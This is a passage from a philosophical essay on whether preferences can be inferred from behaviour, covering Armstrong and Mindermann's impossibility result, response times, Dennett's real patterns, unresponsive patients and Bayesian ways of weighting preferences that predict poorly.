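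Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not determine what a person values. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value to that person of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not identify the reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

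At least three extreme accounts therefore fit anyone perfectly.

| Account | What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Doing exactly what they do in each situation | Always takes the best action |
| Anti-rational | Doing anything other than what they do | Always takes the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows fixed rules that have nothing to do with value |

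Someone who wants to help this person has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that any policy the helper adopts will, on some reward function, do at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

When several theories fit the same facts, people usually prefer the simplest, and Steiner's measure of competence does this by subtracting a model's complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't select the right account here. They define an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any account that fits the person has to generate their behaviour, so adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the account into a program for the behaviour. No account that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour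 itself. A few short instructions are also enough to build each of the three extreme accounts from a description of the behaviour, so none of them can be much more complex than the behaviour. All three are therefore about as simple as any account that fits can be.

If we reverse the sign of both the reward function and the planner in any sensible account of the woman, the new account attributes the opposite preferences to her. It still predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

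Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is probably more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to say which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A description of behaviour already includes this effect, but a sensible account must also classify it as a bias and measure it. Such judgements differ between cultures, and even one person's can change from day to day. This claim about complexity is only a conjecture. Even if it is false, the account with opposite preferences is still as simple as the sensible one.

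Another gap in the result is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the woman was a single symbol and all the others were enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. The gap doesn't help much, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible account would need to know in advance which account that was.

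### How far the theorem reaches

People guess each other's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation, such as that people mostly do what is good for them and that certain kinds of behaviour are mistakes.

A reader called Veedrac objected that the theorem is about mathematical functions, not people. It shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a planner and reward function from their negatives, but it doesn't show that a physical person who skilfully pursues a good life is no simpler than one who pursues a miserable life and always fails. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong answers that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the person. They feel like a fact because humans instinctively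 interpret each other in much the same way. Veedrac found this hard to accept. Which of two things is hotter is a fact, even though a temperature scale could give hotter things lower numbers. In the same way, Veedrac thought, someone who prefers a happy life to one of agony really does prefer it, however an observer represents this.

Veedrac seems right that there is more to a person than their behaviour. If the woman feels relief when her son copes alone and dread when he doesn't, that is excellent evidence that she doesn't secretly want him to fail. But this doesn't refute the theorem, which only concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. Anyone deciding on her behalf will immediately reject the idea that she wants him to fail. They will still have difficulty judging how strong her preference is, because the assumptions people share about each other don't specify how confused she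 is.

### Making the two values compete

The obvious remedy is to look at choices in which the woman can have only one of the two things. If she gives up her window seat whenever her son needs her to get off the bus, she presumably cares more about him. The options then differ in value by 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If she is as confused as before, with *b* at 0.05, she will choose her son's good about 62 per cent of the time. An observer can therefore tell from the majority of her choices which value is greater, without knowing *b*.

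He would need about 50 such choices to have a 95 per cent chance that the majority pointed the right way, and few people face the same painful dilemma 50 times. A clearer choice helps. If someone asks whether she would give up window seats for a year to be sure that her son will be all right, she no longer has to work out what would help him, and will surely say yes at once. But her answer shows only that her son matters more to her than window seats, not how much more. The swaps index has the same limitation, since it ranks preferences without measuring how far apart they are.

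This remedy also assumes that the noise is unbiased, so that mistakes in one direction are no larger than mistakes in the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how the majority of a person's choices can mislead when that assumption fails. Someone chooses repeatedly between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20, and his appetite for risk varies from day to day. On 60 per cent of days he takes the certain payment, which he then prefers by a modest amount. On the other days he takes the lottery, and on the boldest of them he prefers it by a lot. Averaged over all the days, his preference slightly favours the lottery, although he usually turns it down.

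A value that someone feels rarely but strongly could follow this pattern. On most days a man may mildly prefer not to ring his estranged brother, and on a few days he may long to. Most of his choices would suggest that he is better off not ringing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take the average as his true preference, which is natural in their setting, but someone else might think that the days when he longs to ring shouldn't count, or should count for more.

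### Asking for a price

An observer could also try to measure the woman's preference by asking how many window seats she would give up for her son's sake. But the values people state often don't match their choices. In a well-known series of experiments, people tended to choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences and instead form them to fit the question.

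O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that this doesn't follow, because choosing and pricing may be noisy to different degrees. Someone with a stable preference for the safer bet might choose it 90 per cent of the time but price it higher only 55 per cent of the time. Under their basic assumptions, stability requires only that the two percentages be both above half or both below half. It rules out even fewer results for a group of people who differ from each other. Of 323 earlier experiments, only 20 per cent gave results clearly incompatible with stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions about noise that the researchers considered.

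They got a different result with more detailed data, in which the same people both made choices and named prices. Assuming that tastes and noise are both normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. In roughly half the groups people were more cautious when choosing, and in the rest they were more cautious when naming prices. But they stress that a rejection may mean only that the assumptions about noise were wrong.

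Under Steiner's test, a preference that is sensitive to wording is still incompetent, but answers that change with the question may come from a stable preference expressed with noise. Noise can't fully explain every case in which answers vary, though. Claiming that a vague value is strong and stable requires an assumption about the noise, and so does claiming that it is weak.

### How long the choice takes

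People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Psychologists have found this in tasks ranging from comparing numbers to choosing a favourite colour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to avoid assuming a particular shape for the noise. They assume only that the larger the difference a person feels at the moment of choice, the faster they choose.

Their main theorem gives a test for a preference for *x* over *y*. Suppose someone chooses *x* in 60 of 100 trials. The observer counts the choices from fastest to slowest, checking at each point that *x* has been chosen at least as often as *y*. If the count is 20 to 8 after one second, 45 to 25 after two and 60 to 40 at the end, and *x* is never behind, the person prefers *x* on average. If *y* leads early, the person may have a rarer but stronger preference for *y*, and the test is inconclusive. This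 would happen in the lottery example, where the fastest fifth of the man's choices would all be for the lottery, so the observer would have reason not to trust the majority.

Response times can reveal how strong a preference is, as well as which option it favours. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate *d*, with random variation along the way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses such a model, and proves that a learning system can't adapt to every new person from their choices alone, but can if it also has their response times.

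In such a model, if we score each choice of the better option as +1 and of the worse one as −1, the average score divided by the average time equals *d* divided by the threshold. The amount of noise drops out of this ratio, so the observer of the woman and her son could use it to find *d*, but only if he knows the threshold. If the threshold is the same for both of her choices, the model implies that she decides what to do about her son about sixty times faster than she picks a seat, because the large amount of noise in the decision about her son would carry her to one threshold or the other almost at once.

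A loving parent probably takes much longer over decisions about her son because he matters to her, which in the model means she has a higher threshold. An observer who overlooks this will take her slowness as a sign that she hardly cares. If her threshold for decisions about her son is twenty times higher, the two preferences will look equally strong. Impulses also make decision times harder to interpret, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge. A smoker may light a cigarette in a second and spend an hour deciding whether to throw away the packet.

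*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for teaching AI systems how strongly people prefer one answer to another. It warns that response times, which can indicate this strength, also depend on how fast a person works and how complex the task is. The method therefore compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by one person, and uses only their order. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a method that ignored time to predict choices equally well. The response times in those simulations were artificial, and the experiments with language models used agreement between people as the sign of strength instead. Comparing only similar choices seems sensible, but the method wouldn't compare a choice of seat with a decision about a child if it had put them in separate groups for complexity.

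### Looking inside the person's thinking

The remaining option is to find out how the person reached the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except one unlikely pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two opposite aims. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he does have them.

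If an observer could read the procedure she follows, however, he could tell whether she wanted to win or to lose. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer would still need to know that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

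Armstrong's later work looks for preferences in people's mental models. He defines a partial preference as one that exists in such a model and compares two situations that differ in a single respect, as when someone wishes they were rich and not poor. People don't have many of these in mind at once, so he suggests bringing them out with short hypothetical questions. He acknowledges that counting these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

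This approach suits the woman particularly well. She can't reliably tell whether stepping in would help her son, and that uncertainty made her choices erratic. But she can easily imagine having done right by him or having failed him, with everything else the same, and she can compare the two without knowing which action leads to which outcome. If the thought of failing him horrifies her and the thought of an aisle seat only mildly annoys her, an observer has good reason to reject the preference strengths he inferred from her choices.

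It would work less well for the retired teacher with the reference to write, because she could imagine having done right or wrong without having settled what either meant. Armstrong also warns that asking a question can create a preference that wasn't there. A strong reaction to an imagined scene may reflect the scene more than the value, as Kahneman and colleagues argued about the oily bird. The woman's horror would be better evidence if it came back unprompted, for instance if she lay awake after each of her son's scrapes wondering whether she had done the right thing.

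## When a preference predicts too little to count

An observer who knew how much the woman cared about her son could at least have predicted her sleepless nights. Steiner's limit concerns preferences that don't help predict even that much. He asks how important such a preference can be, but doesn't argue for an answer.

Three arguments could support him. The constitutive argument is that to have a preference is to fit a useful pattern, so a person who fits no such pattern has no preference. The evidential argument is that the preference may exist, but the lack of any sign of it is a reason to think it doesn't. The practical argument is that a preference that predicts nothing gives no guidance on how to satisfy it, and so can't affect what anyone should do.

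### Preferences as patterns

The constitutive argument draws on Daniel Dennett's work on whether beliefs and desires are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) shows six frames of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced all six by printing five black bars and adding random noise. The bars are almost perfect in the clearest frame and invisible in the noisiest, frame F.

Sending a frame to a friend dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are clear, describing them and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. Frame F fails this test because it has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description, although the program did start from them.

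Dennett thinks that everyday talk of beliefs and desires picks out real patterns in this sense, because people predict each other so successfully with it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his view that only the success of this strategy can confirm that a belief exists. If the same is true of preferences, the constitutive argument runs as follows:

1. To have a preference is to fit a pattern that helps to predict something.
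2. Some supposed preferences help to predict nothing.
3. So nobody has those preferences, and they can't be important to anyone.

This argument would prove more than Steiner claimed, since he spoke of preferences that people have but that can't matter much. And it rules out a faint preference only if the preference would stay useless however long someone watched. Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger supply of data, so bars too faint to count as real in one frame might save enough bits to count in a larger window. Similarly, a 55 per cent tendency becomes worth including in a model after about 1,400 choices.

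The first premise is also stronger than anything Dennett needs. He argues that people could not interpret each other at all if they couldn't usually predict each other, and that unpredictability is interesting only against this background. In chess, he says, treating an opponent as a rational player usually rules out only 90 per cent of the legal moves. His argument requires a person to be predictable overall, which doesn't imply that each of their preferences has to be useful for prediction. If a man's friends can predict most of what he does, they can understand him when he mentions a wish that makes no difference to his behaviour.

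Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, describes a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that an odd substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He can't do anything to make it so, and since he has no interest of his own in the planet, he may not even feel frustrated. Milligan concludes that the man has a genuine desire without any disposition to act. His affection for his friend predicts a great deal, but this wish adds almost nothing, except that he will be pleased if the theory turns out to be true.

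### Trying to get

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". This supports the first premise less than it seems to, because a sign of wanting isn't wanting itself, and Anscombe thought wanting involved more than trying. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she also required the person to see what he wants as good in some way.

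People also want things without trying to get them. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a mango but isn't willing to go shopping for one. Those who tie desire to action therefore usually say that she is disposed to do whatever she believes would get her a mango, even if she never does it. On this view, a preference only has to predict what someone would do in suitable circumstances, which may never arise.

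This version can deal with Mele's man, who can't even attempt anything after a lightning strike. His preferences no longer predict any of his actions, but he may still be disposed to repair his boat if he recovers. Milligan thinks that paralysed people keep their dispositions, and that this is partly why paralysis is so frustrating. Anyone who accepts this has given up the idea that a preference must help to predict what a person actually does.

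### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson invented the Weather Watchers, in *Mental Reality* (1994), to show that wanting doesn't require even a disposition to act. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes a description of them as intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and desires, but are constitutionally incapable of doing anything. One of them might long for sunshine all morning and be delighted when the clouds part, without any behaviour from which an observer could learn this.

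According to Milligan, Strawson holds that the circumstances that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. So a Weather Watcher isn't disposed to make the sun shine merely because it would if it could. Without this restriction, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into Milligan. Milligan would also exclude changes in what someone thinks desirable or believes would work. Otherwise, he says, Gandhi would have had a disposition to mass murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and believed the time was right.

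In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan cites Smith's 1998 reply to Strawson, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, for the view that it is a quibble to distinguish having a disposition from being disposed to acquire one. For ordinary people it may often be a quibble. If a man doesn't know how to help his sister but would help as soon as he found out, we can easily say either that he is disposed to help or that he is disposed to become so. But a Weather Watcher would have to become a different kind of creature before it could act, and its present longing for sunshine doesn't seem to depend on what that creature would do.

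A defender of the constitutive argument could better object that Strawson simply lists desires among the things the Weather Watchers have. But even if he had mentioned only their feelings, a creature that thinks about sunshine with longing, is miserable in the rain and is overjoyed when it stops would still seem to want sunshine. The story can refute the idea that wanting is a disposition to act without proving Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting closely to pleasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts the refutation but is less convinced by the proposal.

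### Pain that nobody shows

Unlike the Weather Watchers, who are unable to act, Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans choose not to show what they feel. *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)* describes them as people who feel pain as much as anyone else but have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of it. They don't jump when they stub a toe, and they don't jerk their hands back from a hot stove. If they feel pain as others do, they presumably want very much for it to stop.

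But their silence doesn't show that their preferences predict nothing. If we knew that they hated pain but cared even more about not showing it, we could predict their stillness very well. The two preferences cancel out in their behaviour, like those of a smoker who has intense cravings but doesn't smoke.

Putnam, in *Brains and Behavior*, therefore went further and imagined people who never even mention pain. He added that scientists might one day discover and decode brain waves showing that these people were in pain. An essay with the same title, *brains and behavior* (2002), suggests that he needed this addition because the thought experiment would be meaningless if nothing could distinguish these people from people who felt no pain. That is debatable, since a difference might exist even if nobody could detect it. But the addition makes their pain easier to believe in, and it moves the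 evidence from their behaviour to their brains.

### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

Something like Putnam's decoder now exists for some patients with severe brain injuries. In most hospitals, doctors decide whether such a patient is aware by asking them to do something and watching for a response. *Can she hear me?* notes that movement has traditionally been the only reliable sign of awareness. But a patient who can't move may still be able to imagine moving, and researchers can detect this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp.

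In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers gave them instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" and looked for a sustained response on fMRI, EEG or both.

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) |
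| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Some of the 241 patients showed signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 whose behaviour suggested a coma or a vegetative state, 28 (20 per cent) showed brain activity that indicated they were following commands. The people studied were not typical of such patients everywhere, since all had reached specialist centres and many had survived for months. The proportion varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited and tested patients in different ways.

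Following a command requires understanding the words, remembering them and keeping up the effort, so it is much better evidence of a mind at work than a reaction to speech alone. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who can follow commands from others whose brains respond to language without evidence of conscious processing. Following a command isn't the same as having a preference about one's treatment, but someone who can imagine playing tennis on request may well also want the pain to stop or her husband to stay. If she could imagine tennis for "yes" and her own house for "no", a doctor could ask her whether she wants these things.

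Her preference for her husband's company would have been just as real, and just as important to her, the day before the scan. The scan would only have let the doctor find out about it. This is hard to reconcile with the constitutive argument if the pattern has to be in her behaviour.

### Counting feelings and brain activity

The obvious repair is to count more than behaviour among the things a preference can predict. Owens (2014) defends phenomenal dispositionalism, which includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. A Weather Watcher's desire for sunshine would then predict its joy when the clouds part, and the patient's desire for company would predict her relief when her husband arrives. Adding brain activity covers the people who never mention their pain, since a decoder could detect that pain.

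Steiner could accept at least adding brain activity. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he calls his outlook "almost aggressively third-person" and says that the stories people tell about their own values become prominent to an outside observer only if impersonal facts support them. A brain scan provides impersonal facts. But he thinks even the exact state of someone's brain may fit several accounts of what they want, so a decoder would need assumptions about how to read it.

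With this repair, the first premise of the constitutive argument is quite plausible. If a supposed preference made no difference to what someone did, thought or felt, and would have made none in other circumstances, it would be hard to say what having it amounted to. But the repaired argument no longer shows most of what it was meant to show. Steiner explains competence in terms of predicting a person's actions, and the patient's preference may predict none. An observer who works from behaviour can no longer infer that a preference doesn't exist because it is useless to him. The repaired argument excludes only preferences that don't affect even the person's thoughts or feelings, and few people would have thought those important anyway.

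The repair also changes why the pattern matters. The repaired argument treats feelings as something to predict, but they seem to matter for their own sake. A natural reason to count the patient's wish for company is that she is lonely without it, and it would be odd to say instead that it counts because her loneliness is predictable.

### What silence shows

The evidential argument holds on any account of what a preference is, as long as people who have a preference are more likely to show signs of it than people who don't. The absence of any sign is then evidence against the preference, and it is stronger evidence when a person with the preference would have been more likely to show one.

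Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that her father wants to revisit the village where he grew up. Over the next year he has ten chances to go. If he wants to, he will take any given chance 30 per cent of the time, because he has other things to do. If he doesn't want to, he will still go 5 per cent of the time, perhaps to keep a cousin company. By the end of the year he hasn't gone at all. The probability of this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, if he wants to go, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her credence (how confident she should be that he wants to go) is now

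(0.8 × 0.028) / (0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.599) ≈ 0.16.

| Chances he has let pass | Her credence that he wants to go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

One visit would have made a large difference. If he had gone on one of the ten occasions, her credence would be about 0.61.

Suppose that he spent the year in hospital. He was certain not to go, whether he wanted to or not, so his absence from the village is no evidence of what he wanted, and her credence should stay at 0.8. The same applies to Mele's man and to the Weather Watchers, who would not have acted, whatever they wanted. Depression can have nearly the same effect. If it meant that her father would take only 6 per cent of his chances to go even if he badly wanted to, ten missed chances would lower her credence only to 0.78.

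Often an observer doesn't know whether someone was able to act. The father might have been ashamed to admit he couldn't afford the fare. If his daughter thinks it equally likely that he was free to go all year and that something prevented him every time, whatever he wanted, her credence should fall only to about 0.72. She shouldn't treat ten missed chances as ten separate pieces of evidence, because one hidden obstacle could explain them all.

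Brain scans can also miss a patient's ability to follow commands. Of the patients in Bodien and colleagues' study who visibly followed commands, 62 per cent showed no response on fMRI or EEG. The researchers suggest that the tasks may be harder than following a single command at the bedside, and they set strict standards to avoid false positives. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands. If the tests miss this ability 62 per cent of the time and never detect it where it is absent, a negative result should lower the doctor's estimate only to 38 per cent. The true miss rate among unresponsive patients may differ, but a negative result is weak evidence that a patient has no awareness, and even weaker evidence that she has no preferences.

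### Doubt about a preference and its importance

The evidential argument supports discounting our credence that someone has a preference, which is different from discounting the preference's importance. If the father wants to see his village again, his wish may matter to him as much after ten missed chances as before. Suppose the visit is worth 50 on some scale of importance if he wants it, and a dinner out, which he would certainly enjoy, is worth 5. At a credence of 0.16 that he wants the visit, its expected value is still 8. If his daughter can arrange only one, and multiplies importance by credence, she should arrange the visit.

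The separation isn't perfect, because silence can also be evidence of how much someone cares. Suppose she had been 80 per cent sure that her father wanted to go, and had thought a strong wish and a mild one equally likely. If he would take 30 per cent of his chances with a strong wish and 15 per cent with a mild one, ten missed chances should leave her 43 per cent sure that he wants to go. If he does, the odds are now seven to one that the wish is mild. She should therefore expect a visit to matter less to him than she had thought, even assuming he wants one.

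In that case, though, she has learned something about the wish. The wish isn't less important just because it predicted his behaviour poorly. If he was in hospital all year, she has learned nothing about how strong it is.

Steiner's wording fits the evidential argument better than the constitutive one, because he limits the importance that people are "willing to attribute" to a preference. People can reasonably be less willing to attribute importance to a preference when they should have seen signs of it and saw none. But that doesn't answer his question about how important the preference can really be.

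### Knowing what would satisfy someone

The practical argument applies even if everyone agrees that the preference is real and important. A preference can affect a decision only by favouring some options over others. If it predicts nothing, the argument goes, nobody can tell which options it favours, so it can't carry any weight.

This link between prediction and guidance is weaker than it looks. A dead woman's wishes no longer predict her behaviour, but her executors may know exactly what she wanted done with her house. Likewise, the wife of Mele's man may know that he would hate anyone to sell his boat. The executors and the wife learned this from what the woman and the man said and did earlier, so the wishes did once help to predict something. A measure of prediction that covered only the period when someone has to decide would miss this.

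Preferences that predict well can also leave it unclear what would satisfy them. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) give the example of Millie, who wants to drink milk but wouldn't get what she wants by drinking spoiled milk. They argue that someone can want a thing even though not every way of getting it would satisfy their desire. Millie's flatmate could predict that she will go to the fridge but would need to know other things about her to bring the right carton.

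The argument works better for a vague value, such as the retired teacher's wish to do right. A friend who wanted to help her couldn't use that wish to choose between the warm reference and the frank one. But the friend could clearly infer from it that the teacher shouldn't be rushed.

### Answers that look random

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether ordinary voters' opinions can guide anyone. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

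Converse found that answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. On one question, about whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business, the answers closely fitted a model in which one group had settled opinions and never changed sides, while a second group answered as if by tossing a coin. Converse later described the second group as having "non-attitudes".

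If he was right, a politician who wanted to give these people what they wanted would have no evidence of what that was. The constitutive argument would also apply, at least to their opinions on that question, because their answers contained no pattern.

Christopher Achen challenged this reading in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He reanalysed the same interviews, allowing that each answer might be an imprecise measure of a real opinion, and estimated that the underlying opinions were very stable. He also reasoned that if people's answers changed because they had no views, the answers of the least educated and least interested should change by far the most. They changed only slightly more, if at all, so he put most of the blame on vague questions.

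Achen's correction alone doesn't settle whether people have opinions, because it treats random variation in their answers as measurement error, and the answers of a person with no opinion also vary randomly. The answers are therefore as ambiguous as erratic choices. His finding about education is more persuasive, although educated people might also lack opinions on housing policy and be better at hiding it.

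In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried to reduce the noise in people's answers by averaging them across many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable over time than single answers. Adding questions made them more stable still, until they were nearly as stable as people's attachment to a party. The averages also predicted presidential votes far better than single answers did.

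This shows that single answers understate how much opinion there is in the population. But it doesn't show that nearly everyone has an opinion, because averages would also be more stable under Converse's model. Suppose that 30 per cent of people always answer on the same side and 70 per cent toss a coin, which gives his figure of thirteen in twenty. Single answers then correlate at 0.3 between two interviews, while averages of ten such questions correlate at 0.81, because the coin-tossers' answers mostly cancel out and leave the differences between people with settled views.

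Suppose instead that everyone has a real leaning and expresses it in 77 per cent of answers. Thirteen in twenty people would again give the same answer twice, and the averages would still have a correlation of about 0.81. But fewer people would end up near the middle. With ten questions, about 17 per cent would split their answers 5–5 or 6–4, compared with about 46 per cent under Converse's model. To find out whether a particular voter has a preference, one therefore has to look at how that voter's answers are distributed and can't rely on the correlation for the whole group.

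The averages weaken the practical argument. A person whose answer about housing changes from one interview to the next may still reliably want the government to do more, or less, about the economy overall. That gives a politician some guidance, but not on whether to build the flats. Similarly, the bird survey suggested that people cared about waterfowl but had no settled price in mind.

### A cut-off or a gradual discount

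Steiner's "limit" could mean that a preference stops counting once it predicts too little, or that it counts for less the less it predicts. The constitutive argument supports a cut-off, since someone either has a preference or doesn't. But Dennett's test puts the cut-off where the pattern no longer shortens a description of the person's behaviour, and the repaired version of the argument puts it lower still, where a preference makes no difference even to what someone feels. Almost every preference that people argue about is above that point.

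The evidential argument supports a gradual discount. Each chance the father lets pass lowers his daughter's credence in his wish a little, but never to zero. If she ignored any wish of his with a credence below 0.2, this one would count after nine missed chances, when her credence is 0.204, but not after ten. With an importance of 50, its expected value would fall from about 10 to zero at the tenth missed chance. Without the cut-off, it would fall to about 8.

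A cut-off based on how well a model predicts overall could be even worse. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a good model of a woman called Ella and accept their wrong predictions as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, Jones's model may not be worse in general, since Brown may have been wrong just as often about whether she would order steak or lobster. This is reasonable as a point about prediction, but someone who has to look after Ella can't treat the two mistakes as equal. If wanting to die helps to predict only one act in her life, a model may predict very well without it, but that doesn't justify ignoring it.

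A cut-off still has some advantages. It saves effort, because people can't consider every wish that someone might conceivably have. It also protects against invented wishes. A son who wants to sell his paralysed mother's house might claim that she has always secretly wanted him to have the money. If he adds that this mattered to her more than anything, even a tiny credence in this wish would give it a large expected value.

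A gradual discount can deal with most such claims if people choose their starting credence carefully. When a person is unable to act, an observer's credence stays where it was, high or low. The daughter could stay 80 per cent sure about the village only because she had some earlier reason to believe it, such as the way her father talked about the place. If the son has no such evidence, his claim starts with a very low credence, and his mother's paralysis does not raise it. Her supposed longing is also suspiciously convenient for him, so his word is weak evidence. He also needs evidence that the longing is as enormously important as he claims.

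A preference that favours none of the available options has no effect on the choice between them, however certain and important it is. It regains its full effect as soon as someone offers an option it favours. The practical argument therefore supports neither a general cut-off nor a steady discount. The teacher's wish to do right doesn't help her choose between the two letters, but if the former pupil offered her money for the warm one, that wish would settle the matter.

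## Ways to weight preferences that predict poorly

Without a general cut-off, an observer still has to decide how much each barely predictive preference should count. The example of the woman on the bus shows how much the choice of weighting rule matters. She prefers a window seat and takes one 88 per cent of the time. She would also rather let her son sort out his own trouble, but does so only 62 per cent of the time. On her own scale of importance, she rates the preference about her son at 10 and the one for the seat at 0.5.

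An observer could ignore any preference she follows less than three-quarters of the time, weight each preference by the strength her choices suggest, or multiply each preference's importance by his credence that she has it. Suppose his credence is 0.6 for the preference about her son and 0.99 for the one about the seat.

| Rule | Weight of the preference about her son | Weight of the window seat |
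|---|---|---|
| Exclude inconsistent preferences | 0 | 0.5 |
| Use the strength her choices suggest | 0.5 | 2 |
| Multiply importance by credence | 6 | 0.5 |

Only multiplication puts her son first, and it tolerates large mistakes. Even if the observer put the importance of her preference about her son at 1 instead of 10, he would still rank it slightly above the seat. But he can't infer that importance from her choices, so he has to rely on evidence such as her sleepless nights. Much of the appeal of using the strength her choices suggest is that it requires only a record of what she does.

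To multiply, the observer must also be clear about what he is unsure of. The figure of 6 is correct only if she either wants to leave her son to it or doesn't mind either way. Suppose instead that there is a 40 per cent chance that she would rather step in, and just as strongly. The expected benefit of leaving her son to it is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is still four times the weight of the seat. But finding out what she wants would be worth more. If the observer knew, he could leave her son to it only when she wanted that, and the expected benefit would rise from 2 to 6. The gain of 4 is eight times what the window seat is worth to her. When a preference is important but unclear, it may be best to find out more before acting on it.

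### Leaving out choices that conflict

Economists have developed more careful versions of exclusion. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold across all settings that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. They prove that these rankings are never circular, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices leaves more options unranked.

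Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever it is offered with just one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. One could argue that buying nothing is best for him, since he chose that from the full range, or that strawberry is, since he chose it when the decision was easier. Bernheim and Rangel accept both judgements as possible and don't decide between them.

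They would treat the woman the same way. Sometimes she steps in and sometimes she doesn't, so neither counts as better for her. This differs from giving her preference zero weight, which would mean that it doesn't matter which happens. Still, anyone choosing between her son's good and her window seat has nothing to count in favour of her son's good. The strict rule doesn't rank the seats either, because she takes the aisle about one time in eight.

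A looser version would follow whatever someone ordinarily chooses and disregard rare exceptions. It would keep the preference for the window seat but probably not the woman's preference about her son, since exceptions that make up 38 per cent of cases aren't rare. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this version. First, it is unclear how to count settings, because small changes to one setting can create many more. Second, a person may decide best in a rare setting. The woman might judge well only on the few occasions when she has talked to her son first.

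Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't mean they want to be run over. To identify such mistakes, an observer may use evidence other than choices, including brain scans and simple tests of what the person knew. If the woman steps in only when she wrongly believes that her son is in danger, the observer can set those occasions aside, and her remaining choices will be consistent. This could work well for people who don't know how to get what they want, but it wouldn't help the speech therapist, who understands both jobs.

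### Learning from people who choose consistently

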